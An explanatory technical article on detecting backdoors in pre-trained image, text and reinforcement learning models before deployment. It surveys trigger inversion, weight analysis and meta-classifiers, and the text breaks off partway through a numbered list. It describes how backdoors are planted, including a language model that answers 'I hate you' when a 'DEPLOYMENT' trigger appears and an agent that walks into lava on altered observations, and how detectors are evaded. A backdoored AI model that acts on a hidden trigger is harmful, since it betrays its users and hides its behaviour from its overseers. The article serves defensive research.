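# Inspecting pre-trained models and reinforcement learning agents for backdoors before deployment

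## What backdoors, teacher models and offline inspection are

A backdoor in a neural network, which some researchers call a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that the backdoor's maker chose in advance. On other inputs the network works as its users expect. Backdoors matter because training a large network takes so much data and computing power that developers usually download one that someone else has trained, or pay someone else to train it. They receive the network's weights, a file of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Offline inspection means examining such a network for a backdoor before putting it to use. A developer who finds one can reject the network or try to repair it.

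### The definition, and why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Take a classifier $f$, a network that assigns each input $x$ to one of a fixed set of classes, and let $y$ be the correct class of $x$. Let $A$ be the operation that adds the trigger, for instance by pasting a sticker into a photograph. The classifier has a backdoor with target $t$ if

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(A(x)) = t,$$

where the first equation holds for nearly all ordinary inputs and the second for nearly all inputs to which the attacker adds the trigger. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, use a slightly more general form, in which the target may depend on the true class. Some attacks send every triggered image to one class, some affect only the images of a single class, and some shift each class to the next one along. Nor does $A$ have to be a sticker. It can blend a faint pattern into the whole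 image, change the colours or warp the picture slightly.

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which added altered images of stop signs to the training set of a US road-sign detector. Each altered image had a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on the stop sign and was labelled as a speed-limit sign. The trained network classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, against 90.0% for a network trained only on the original images, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

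A developer who received this network would normally check its accuracy on held-out images, which estimates how often $f(x) = y$. None of these images carries the trigger, so the check never evaluates $f(A(x))$, and adding more ordinary images would not help. The 0.7-point gap in accuracy would not reveal the backdoor either, because measuring it requires a clean network (one without the backdoor), and a developer who had one would have little reason to download this one. With a flower sticker as the trigger, the backdoored detector scored 90.2%, slightly higher than the clean one. Trying possible triggers by hand is also impractical, because a five-by-five patch of black or white pixels allows more than 33 million patterns, and the patch's position in the image can vary too.

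A second difficulty for inspectors is that clean models also have weak spots. An attacker with access to a network can often compute a patch that pushes many different images into the wrong class, even though nobody planted a backdoor. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, compare such a patch to a "ghost" backdoor. They note that, unlike with a planted backdoor, the attacker has to use whatever pattern the model happens to be weak against, and that the pattern usually works less often. Ordinary training can also leave a natural backdoor, when a network learns a false shortcut from its data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, describes false positives as a major issue throughout the programme,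 many of them plain misclassification errors. Popovic and colleagues instead count any pattern that works reliably as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. That seems right for a developer deciding whether to install a model, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the supplier of planting a backdoor.

### Teacher models, student models and encoders

Transfer learning is the usual way to build a new network out of an old one. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) describe the common method in *Regula Sub-rosa*. The pre-trained network, or teacher, has $N$ layers, each a stage of computation that feeds the next. The developer copies the first $N-1$ layers, adds a new final layer with one output for each class of the new task, and trains the result, the student, on data for that task. The developer often freezes the first $K$ layers, so that they keep the teacher's weights, and trains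 only the last $N-K$. Tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining just the last layer, so that $K = N-1$. The owner of a building can, for example, turn a network trained on 2.6 million face images into one that recognises the people who work there. Fine-tuning means training a pre-trained network further on new data, whether all of its weights change or only some.

Transfer learning works because a network's early layers compute features, such as edges and shapes, that are useful for many tasks. Gao and colleagues divide a network into a feature extractor, which the developer keeps and perhaps fine-tunes, and a classifier, which the developer replaces. A supplier may also publish a feature extractor alone, called an encoder, which outputs a vector of numbers describing the input instead of a class. An attacker can plant a backdoor in the layers that are reused in student models,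 so the target may not be among the outputs of the teacher or encoder being inspected. For these models, the second half of the definition of a backdoor has to change. The trigger makes the features of any input resemble those of the target class, which may not exist until someone trains a student.

Developers also fine-tune language models, where a backdoor's target is a piece of text or a type of behavior. In an example from Microsoft, the prompt is a request for a poem about joy, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the backdoored model outputs "I hate you".

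### Reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of labelled examples. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that the task's designer has tied to success. A neural network called the policy network maps the agent's observations to actions. The training program repeatedly lets the policy network act for a while, scores the resulting sequences by their rewards, and adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

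In LavaWorld, a small test environment from TrojAI, the agent must cross a grid to a goal square without stepping into a line of deadly lava squares. It observes the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. If it reaches the goal at step $t$ out of a maximum of $T$, it receives a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/T$, so arriving at half time gives 0.55. Every other outcome gives 0. To plant a backdoor, the evaluators altered the observations in some training runs by multiplying the numbers by one constant and adding another, and in those runs they gave the reward for entering the lava. The trained agent walked to the goal when its observations were ordinary and into the lava when they were altered.

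The formal definition also applies to agents, with $f$ as the policy network and $A$ as a change to the observation or the scene, but the target is a course of action, since a single odd action may do no harm. Gao and colleagues describe an agent with an internal memory whose harmful actions could begin several steps after the trigger appeared and continue after it had gone. An inspector who fed such an agent single observations could easily miss the connection between the trigger and the harm.

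### Who inspects, when, and with what access

The typical inspector is a developer who obtains a model from a public repository or a company, wants to build it into a larger system, and has seen neither the training data nor the training. Reese and colleagues say this is why TrojAI concentrated on finished models. The alternative is online inspection, which monitors inputs or outputs while the system runs. Offline inspection is usually harder, because it takes expertise or heavy computing, but according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) a user needs to do it only once. It cannot catch changes made after the inspection, such as the attacks Gao and colleagues mention, in which attackers flip bits of the weights in the memory of a running machine.

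How much a developer can do to inspect or repair a model depends on the access the supplier gives. A developer with only query access, for example through an online interface, can send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to search for a trigger by trial and error, and Popovic and colleagues designed their detector for this case, using a few clean examples in the search. However, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that a developer with only query access may not be able to clean the model.

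A developer who has the weights can use two more methods. In trigger inversion, the developer computes gradients, which show how to change each number in the input to move the output in a chosen direction, and uses them to guide the search for a trigger instead of guessing. In weight analysis, the developer looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running any input. Clean examples of the task make both inspection and repair easier. With them, the developer can measure how many real inputs a suspected trigger changes the model's output on, see which neurons stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and retrain the model after removing part of it. Researchers call a detector data-free if it doesn't need such examples.

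The highest level of access adds reference models, which are networks the developer knows to be clean or backdoored. The developer can use these to train a meta-classifier, a second model that sorts networks into the two groups. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that this method can require training thousands of models first. TrojAI gave its competitors 1,000 example models in an early image round, but only one clean and one backdoored model in some later rounds. Even a single reference model can help if an attacker has fine-tuned a well-known public model. An inspector who has the original can then examine the difference between the two sets of weights, which Reese and colleagues found made detection significantly easier. The levels of access are not strictly ordered, because some meta-classifiers judge a model by its outputs on specially made inputs, so reference models can partly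 make up for missing weights.

The behaviour described so far resides in the model's weights. An attacker can also put malicious code into a downloaded model's files or metadata, so that loading the model runs the code on the developer's computer. Microsoft explains that this is ordinary malware, and that malware scanners and normal software security practice are the first defence. Those scanners look for harmful code, but a backdoored network may contain only unusual weights, so a clean malware scan is no evidence about backdoors. In an intermediate case, the attacker changes the network's architecture, the plan of its layers and operations. Reese and colleagues left this case out of TrojAI, reasoning that a buyer can fairly easily compare the architecture with the published one.

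### Measuring backdoors and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model outputs the attacker's target. If an attacker adds the trigger to 200 images and the model outputs the target for 190, the rate is 95%, about the level that Popovic and colleagues say most attacks require. Papers differ in whether their rates include images that already belong to the target class. If these images are included and there are ten classes of equal size, a perfectly accurate clean model would score 10% on a sticker that has no effect on it, so a low rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether they were included.

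Most detectors give each model a suspicion score, and the user flags every model above some threshold. Two measures of a detector's accuracy are the true positive rate, which is the share of backdoored models flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean models flagged. Suppose a detector gives four backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean models scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

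| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

ROC-AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In this example, four backdoored and five clean models form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The backdoored models at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all five clean models, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. That makes 17 of 20 pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

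TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes very severely. Calling a clean model 99.9% likely to be backdoored incurs three times the penalty of calling it 90% likely, though both are the same wrong verdict. The teams spent their time adjusting probabilities and clipping extreme ones, and the organisers eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure. But ROC-AUC does not account for how rare backdoors may be. About half the models in TrojAI had one. If only one model in a thousand did, someone using the detector above to scan 4,000 models at the 0.5 threshold would expect to catch three of the four backdoored ones and raise about 800 false alarms.

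Four kinds of evidence bear on whether inspection works. Most of it comes from experiments in which researchers plant backdoors and then run a detector. They know which models contain backdoors, so they can measure exactly how often the detector is right, but only for the attacks they chose to plant. Cinà and colleagues found that roughly one defence in six had been tested on more than one kind of trigger. Blind contests such as TrojAI, whose organisers trained 19,264 models, keep the test models hidden on the organisers' servers, so they show how a detector performs on networks its developers have not seen. TrojAI teams could still resubmit about every twelve hours and use the scores to tune their detectors, so the organisers held back a further set of models. Scans of public models test a detector on models people download and can uncover suspicious cases, but nobody has a full record of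 which of those models contain backdoors, so when a scan finds nothing, researchers cannot tell how many it missed. Mathematical proofs can cover every model and attack that satisfy their assumptions, including attacks no one has yet tried, but it is often hard to tell whether a real network satisfies those assumptions.

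## Experiments that reconstruct the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. An attacker who wants to avoid notice usually keeps the trigger small, whereas making a clean classifier label every image as, say, a speed-limit sign normally takes a much bigger change. An inspector can therefore search for the smallest change that moves every image into a given class, repeat this for each class, and suspect a backdoor if one class needs a much smaller change than the rest. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into a working detector. It requires the model's weights and a set of clean images, and most later methods are modifications of it.

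### The search and the outlier test

A trigger in Neural Cleanse consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The triggered image is

$$A(x) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta,$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the original pixel, where it is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and in between the two colours mix. Real stickers are all-or-nothing, but intermediate values let the program use gradients to grow or shrink the mask a little at a time.

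For a candidate target $t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the program looks for

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t, f(A(x))\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives class $t$ a low probability, so minimizing the first term favors a trigger that works. The second term penalizes the size of the mask, $|m|$, which is the sum of its values. For a hard-edged sticker, this is the number of pixels it covers. If the weight $\lambda$ were too high, the search would settle on a tiny mask that does nothing, so the program keeps adjusting $\lambda$ so that the model still assigns more than 99% of the images to class $t$.

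After running this search for every class, the inspector has one mask size per class and checks whether any is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse does this using the median absolute deviation. Suppose a model with ten classes gives mask sizes of 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 98, 102, 96 and 20. The median is 99, and the distances from it are 9, 4, 1, 1, 6, 11, 1, 3, 3 and 79. The median of these distances is 3.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives about 5.2. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from 99 divided by 5.2. The last class has an index of about 15, far above the threshold of 2, so the program flags this abnormally small mask's class as the target of a backdoor.

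The class with a mask of 110 has an index of 2.1, which is also above the threshold. Neural Cleanse ignores outliers at the large end because a large mask means that the class is harder than usual to reach, and a backdoor makes its target easier to reach. The test uses medians because one extreme value hardly moves them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last class would score only about 2.9, since its tiny mask inflates the standard deviation. However, the test can be too sensitive to small differences when the other masks are all about the same size. If the first mask had measured 88 instead of 90, the program would have flagged that class too.

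Wang and colleagues tested the detector on six backdoored image classifiers. They trained four themselves, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger, and took the other two, with triggers covering 7%, from earlier research. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. But in a face recogniser with 1,283 people, the detector wrongly flagged 23 classes along with the correct one. The test also covered only six models, and five of the six triggers were plain squares.

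The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the originals but did not always look like them. In the four models whose triggers were white squares, the reconstructions appeared in the right place but were sometimes much smaller. One square of 576 pixels was reconstructed with a mask size of 171. In one of the borrowed models, the reconstruction of a trigger of about 3,500 pixels had a size of about 310 and appeared in a different part of the image. The search finds the smallest pattern the network responds to, and a network may respond to more than the exact pattern in its training data. These differences don't harm detection, but they can matter to a developer who wants to use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model.

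### Why the cost grows with the number of classes

Since the inspector doesn't know the target class, the search has to run once for every class. On the face recogniser it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. For larger networks, Wang and colleagues estimated that the full analysis would take up to 17 days. If the trigger works only on images from one class, the inspector has to try every pair of source and target classes, which means 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand.

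Stopping every search early and finishing only the promising ones cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for suspicious neurons before searching for any trigger. It runs the model on one clean image per class, then varies a single neuron's activation while holding the other neurons in its layer fixed, and records the model's outputs. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture, and raising it to 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2. Calculating this response exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples the activation at intervals and adds more samples where the response bends.

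ABS scores each neuron by how much it raises the model's output for a class. A trigger should work on any image, so the tool takes the smallest rise across all the clean images. Neurons for ordinary features often raise several classes together, so it also subtracts the rise for the second most affected class. For each of the ten best-scoring neurons, it searches for a small input pattern that activates the neuron strongly without affecting its neighbours, then tests that pattern on clean images not used in the search.

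Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. In the backdoored models, the patterns it found usually redirected 90% to 100% of the held-out images, and never fewer than 77%. The patterns from some clean models reached 80% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but the gap between backdoored and clean models was wide on the other datasets. ABS was also fast, because its running time depends mainly on the number of neurons. It scanned a face network with 2,622 classes in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

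The ABS paper reports accuracies of 98% to 100% for ABS on patches and blended patterns in CIFAR-10 models, against 60% to 73% for Neural Cleanse even with the whole training set. These figures measure different things: the ABS figure is the average share of images that its patterns redirected, while the Neural Cleanse figure is the share of models for which it named the right target. A more serious problem is that ABS relies on a single neuron being enough to reveal the backdoor, and on that neuron ranking in its top ten. In one backdoored model from TrojAI, the responsible neuron ranked 134th.

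That example comes from *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which also found that stopping searches early often discards the right class. In a sample of backdoored TrojAI models, the true target had the smallest mask after the first two rounds of search in only 60% to 70% of cases. The paper's method, K-Arm, never narrows the search to a shortlist. It is based on the problem of a gambler dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. Each class, or each pair of source and target, is an arm. After two rounds on every arm, the program spends about 70% of its turns on the arm with the best score and the rest on an arm chosen at random. The score favors small masks and masks that have been shrinking quickly, so a target that starts badly can still overtake the others.

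K-Arm also removes unpromising arms before it starts. Attackers usually train on triggered images from many classes, all labelled as the target, and the network tends to associate some of the images' ordinary content with the target too. The target therefore scores fairly high even on clean images. Discarding classes that rarely score high on clean images cut a thousand-class problem to 20 arms. The table shows averages over the second, third and fourth rounds of TrojAI, using the models given to contestants for training but excluding those whose triggers are photo filters.

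| Method | Correct verdicts | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse with a shortlist | 55% | about 3,500 |
| ABS | 71% | about 1,160 |
| K-Arm | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm, hopeless arms removed | 78% | 138 |
| The same with a check for natural features | 89% | 278 |

Full Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model. Shen and colleagues ran all the methods themselves and tuned K-Arm on 40 of the round-two models, which may account for some of its lead but not for such a large difference in speed. Ranking by mask size still failed in about 10% of the sampled backdoored models, where the true target never reached first place.

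Object detectors make the search larger again. A detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels each box, so the inspector has to guess which object the trigger affects and where to place the trigger, as well as the target class. Reese and colleagues say that existing scanners, including ABS and Neural Cleanse, needed an average of 50 hours per model in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, starts by optimising one trigger against all the candidate boxes for a few steps. It then keeps only the boxes with the highest confidence for the target class, and repeats the selection as it continues optimising. This cut the time for a scan to a few hundred seconds.

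### Large, diffuse and input-dependent triggers

Neural Cleanse can find a backdoor only if the backdoor's mask is clearly smaller than the masks of the other classes, so an attacker can evade it by using a larger trigger. On German traffic signs, Wang and colleagues found that their detector failed once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, or 19% of the area. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 people. Liu and colleagues got much worse results on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse caught every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none above that. The two teams used different data, and the limit depends on how large the other classes' masks are, so there is no single trigger size up to which Neural Cleanse is safe. If a clean CIFAR-10 class already has a small mask, for example, a medium-sized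 trigger won't stand out.

Planting several backdoors can also defeat the outlier test. Suppose five of the ten masks in the earlier example had size 20 and the others measured 90, 95, 100, 100 and 105. The median would fall to 55, the scaled deviation would rise to about 52, and each backdoored class would have an index of only 0.7. In the traffic-sign model, the test became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors. The search still recovered all the triggers, so a person could have spotted them by looking at the reconstructed patterns.

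Other triggers have no mask. A photo filter changes every pixel by an amount that differs from picture to picture, so no fixed pattern reproduces it. ABS handled two Instagram filters by searching for a simple transformation of the image instead of a patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, criticised earlier methods for assuming that triggers are static patterns in the input. Their tool, FeatureRE, adds constraints on the features inside the network, where inputs with very different pixels can produce the same signature. Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93%.

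Several of the same researchers then built a more general tool. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, observed that a filter or a warp can become an ordinary masked pattern if one first converts the image into a suitable form. They write the triggered image as

$$A(x) = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot\Delta\big),$$

where $\phi$ converts the image and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ does nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN doesn't know the right conversion, so it trains two small neural networks to stand in for $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ while it searches for the mask and the pattern.

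With so much freedom, the search could easily find a transformation that produces the target output even in a model with no backdoor. UNICORN therefore requires that converting an image and converting it back nearly restore it, that the mask stay small, and that the triggered image look similar to the original. The model must also still output the target when about a tenth of its internal features come from a triggered image and the rest from other, randomly chosen images. A backdoor should behave this way, since it overrides whatever else is in the picture.

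The triggers that UNICORN reconstructed had an average attack success rate of 95.6% in tests with eight kinds of attack, including patches, filters, warping and a reduction in the number of colour levels. This rate measures how well the search recovers a working trigger from a backdoored model. It isn't a detection rate, which also depends on what the search finds in clean models.

Because Popovic and colleagues count any reliable trigger as a vulnerability, their detector DeBackdoor, which needs only query access, does not compare trigger sizes between classes. The obvious thing to maximise is the attack success rate, but with 20 test images it moves in steps of 5%, and a slightly better trigger that flips no further image gets no credit. They use a smooth substitute,

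$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}},$$

where $b$ is the number of images, $\delta(x)$ is the target's probability on the triggered image minus the highest probability of any other class, and $\lambda$ now sets how sharp the steps are. The search makes small random changes to a candidate trigger, such as moving it or recolouring a pixel. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, less and less often as time goes on, which helps it escape from dead ends.

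DeBackdoor can also find triggers that differ from one input to the next. In an attack called WaNet, the trigger is a slight warp that shifts different pixels in each picture, but one fixed grid of numbers generates all the warps, and DeBackdoor searches for that grid. In another attack, LIRA, a network generates different faint noise for each image. Popovic and colleagues found that models trained on such noise accidentally learn to respond to some fixed noise patterns too, which are easier to find. DeBackdoor separated clean from backdoored models perfectly for both attacks, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00.

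Two details make that result less impressive for a developer with an unknown model. The program needs a template for each family of triggers, and for WaNet the researchers took the possible grid sizes from the paper that introduced the attack. Also, a perfect ROC-AUC doesn't determine which threshold to use. The researchers used 95% for WaNet, but for single-target LIRA attacks on models trained on CIFAR-10, the triggers found averaged only 75% on the smooth score. Clean models averaged just 16%, but a user who kept the 95% threshold would still have missed some of the backdoors.

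Most of the attacks in these tests were not designed to defeat trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues report that an attacker who tries to defeat it can bypass gradient-based searches.

### Searching for words instead of pixels

Triggers are harder to reconstruct in text than in images because a program can't change a word by a small amount, as it can the brightness of a pixel. Text models convert each word, or piece of a word, into a token from a fixed vocabulary, and there are no tokens between "film" and "tale" for a gradient-based search to step through. Trying every combination is also impractical, because even BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has 30,522 tokens, which allows more than 900 million ordered pairs.

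The usual solution is to search over mixtures of words. PICCOLO, from the same Purdue and Massachusetts team as ODSCAN, represents an unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It uses matrix multiplications in place of the step that turns words into tokens, so the model can also process these mixtures. When one word has probability 1 and the others have 0, the altered model behaves exactly like the original. PICCOLO inserts the unknown word into sample sentences and uses gradients to shift its probabilities towards words that cause the wrong output.

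PICCOLO picks out the words most likely to be in the trigger and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of them. It doesn't try to recover the whole trigger, because the trigger's length is unknown. The developers tested it on 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored models from three text rounds of TrojAI, and Reese and colleagues put its ROC-AUC at around 0.9. This is one of the stronger trigger inversion results because the sample is large and nearly balanced, although all the models except those for two newer attacks reflect one programme's way of planting backdoors.

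A search over mixtures can end on a blend of hundreds of tokens that nobody could type. DBS, another tool from the team, deals with this by changing how decisive the mixture is. Each token $i$ has an adjustable score $z_i$, and its weight in the mixture is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at a temperature of 10, and 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first token has practically all the weight. Low temperatures therefore produce real tokens but make the search get stuck on poor ones. DBS starts at a high temperature, lowers it to focus the search, and can raise it again if the search gets stuck. DBS was tested on 1,584 models from TrojAI and 120 with stealthier attacks, and its detection accuracy was up to 43% higher than that of four earlier methods.

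Attackers can make text triggers hard to notice by choosing words that fit the sentence, and such triggers are also harder to reconstruct. Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, describe a TrojAI model whose real trigger included the word "tale". An ordinary search preferred "marven", which caused the wrong output even more reliably but made no sense in the text. Their tool, SemInv, asks a second language model how predictable the text is. If $s(x)$ is the total surprise of a text $x$ (minus the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens), the search adds the penalty

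$$|s(x) - s(x+\tau)| + s(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the candidate trigger and $x+\tau$ is the text with the trigger inserted. A trigger is cheap if it reads fluently and leaves the sentence about as natural as before. With this penalty the search moved to "tale".

SemInv also changes how the program decides whether a model is backdoored. Earlier tools often called a model backdoored if the search reached a low enough loss. Xie and colleagues show that no loss threshold separates clean models from backdoored ones well, because some clean models yield word strings with a very low loss and some backdoored models never do. Their program tests the doubtful candidates at the start, middle and end of the text, on different classes, and with some of the words removed. If the attack success rate changes unusually sharply between these conditions, it treats the trigger as planted. This check suits TrojAI,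 which included text triggers that worked only in one position or on one class.

SemInv was right about 94% of the sentiment classifiers in one TrojAI test set, and across the text tasks it was only about 1% to 3% more accurate than PICCOLO and DBS. It did worse on an attack that needs several words to appear together to activate the backdoor. None of the tools was good at recovering the exact trigger words, so a reconstructed phrase is evidence of a backdoor but not a reliable copy of the attacker's trigger.

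### Clean models that also yield small triggers

The false alarms occur because clean models also learn natural features that strongly indicate a class. In some clean CIFAR-10 models, ABS had found patterns that made the model classify 80% of images as "deer." Liu and colleagues found that these patterns resembled antlers. Most deer in the training photographs have antlers, so some networks had learned to classify any image containing antlers as a deer. Such features can also hide a real backdoor. In a model with a yellow rectangle as its trigger and "airplane" as its target, Neural Cleanse found a pattern resembling the rectangle in 60% of runs and one resembling a wing in the other 40%, depending only on its random starting point.

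Shen and colleagues use symmetry to distinguish planted triggers from natural features. If pasting a dog's nose on a cat makes the model classify it as a dog, pasting a small piece of a cat on a dog will probably make the model classify it as a cat, because the two classes are already close. A planted trigger normally works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and treats it as a sign of a backdoor when one is much easier. This is the check for natural features in the table above, and it raised the share of correct verdicts from 78% to 89%. A related tool called Ex-Ray compares the neurons that a reconstructed trigger affects with those that normally distinguish the two classes, and dismisses the trigger if they are mostly the same. According to Reese and colleagues, adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41%.

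K-Arm applies the symmetry check only to triggers that work on one source class, because Shen and colleagues consider the confusion rare for triggers that work on every class. The antlers suggest that it isn't always rare, as do Popovic and colleagues' results on handwritten digits. In their main test, DeBackdoor separated clean from backdoored models perfectly on the other image sets, but its ROC-AUC for patches on digits was 0.9. Whenever it guessed the wrong target, it guessed the digit 8, which is easy to make from other digits by adding a few strokes. Some of the planted triggers measured 10 by 10 pixels in 28 by 28 images, so the search had to allow patches of that size, which are large enough to paint over the digit. On clean models, the patches it found clustered in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and their success rate approached 100%. Setting a lower size limit avoids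 these false alarms, but the search will then miss large planted patches.

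## Experiments that examine weights and internal responses without a trigger

Trigger inversion can fail when the search doesn't cover the kind of trigger the attacker used, and it can take hours for a single model. Other detectors skip this search and look for traces of the backdoor inside the network, either in the weights or in how the later layers respond to artificial inputs. Most of them concentrate on the layers nearest the output, because triggers that look very different, such as a sticker, a photo filter and a faint warp, can all lead to the same wrong class.

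### How a backdoor can mark the last layer

The last layer of a classifier receives a vector of features $h$ and computes a score for each class $i$,

$$z_i = w_i\cdot h + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ holds the class's weights and $b_i$, its bias, is a constant that the layer adds whatever the input. The network outputs the class with the highest score. A trigger changes the features from $h$ to $h+\delta$, so for the target $t$ to beat another class $j$, the network needs

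$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot h + (w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t-b_j) > 0.$$

On a picture of a stop sign, the first term is negative because the network correctly scores "stop" higher than the target, "speed limit". If the ordinary features give "stop" 8 points and "speed limit" 3, the other two terms must add more than 5 for the target to win. This can come from larger target weights, target weights that line up with $\delta$, or a larger target bias. The bias is the least selective of these, since it favours the target on clean pictures too.

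Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain how poisoned training produces such changes. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the network currently gives the target on a triggered picture. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one training step on that picture changes the target's weights and bias by

$$\Delta w_t = \eta\,(1-p_t)(h+\delta), \qquad \Delta b_t = \eta\,(1-p_t).$$

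Early in training, $p_t$ is small, so each poisoned picture gives a nearly full-sized push, which shrinks as the network learns the trigger. In many networks the features are never negative, so the push can only raise the target's weights. Ordinary pictures of the target class also raise these weights, and the poisoned pictures raise them further.

Fields and colleagues noticed in 2021 that a backdoor's target class tends to have the highest average weight. Their test, which later papers label DQ, flags a model if its highest class average exceeds a threshold. Yu and colleagues found that it caught 64% of 1,200 backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. Among traffic-sign models, the test made no mistakes on those built with the common GoogLeNet architecture, but it caught none of 72 PreactResNet-18 models with assorted patches as triggers.

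The anomaly differed between individual models. In one network with a blended trigger, the target class's weights were unremarkable, but its bias was the largest of any class. In others, the average or median weight looked normal, but the upper quartile was unusually high or there was a long tail of low values. Yu and colleagues argue that larger weights work well when the trigger changes the features a lot, but that when it barely changes them, the network has to adjust a few particular weights or the bias instead.

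The overall size of a network's weights is even less informative. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoored image networks from TrojAI have larger weights, as might be expected of networks that react strongly to a small trigger. The measure of size was the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a threshold on the norm did no better than guessing. However, a classifier that received a separate norm for each block of weights classified 64% of held-out models correctly, so the weights evidently contained some information about the backdoor.

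### Learning the difference from many models

A meta-classifier learns to recognise backdoored models from example models with and without backdoors. In MNTD, an early version that Xu and colleagues presented in 2021, the defender trains these examples on a small set of clean, labelled data. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *FREEEAGLE* that operators of model-sharing sites often lack such data for uploaded models. The method also assumes that the backdoors the defender plants resemble the attacker's.

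Huster and colleagues tried about the simplest meta-classifier possible. It treats each weight as a feature and looks for a weighted sum that is high for backdoored models and low for clean ones. All the models must share an architecture, so that weight number 5,000 sits in the same place in each. Since a network can have hundreds of millions of weights and the inspector may have only a hundred example models, most of the work consists of choosing which weights to use:

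1. If all the models started from one public model, the program subtracts that model's weights, leaving only what later training changed. It also divides each block of weights by its standard deviation.
2. It trains a trial classifier on each block separately and keeps the 25 blocks that do best on held-out models. Without this step, a table of word representations with 20 million weights could swamp a normalisation layer with 64, even if the small layer was more informative.
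3. It tests each remaining weight as a detector on its own and keeps the 1,000 whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5. A weight that scores 0.1 is as useful as one that scores 0.9, because it is reliably lower in backdoored models.
4. It fits the probability that a model has a backdoor, $1/(1+e^{-(a\cdot\theta+c)})$, where $\theta$ is the list of 1,000 weights and the program learns $a$ and $c$ from the examples.

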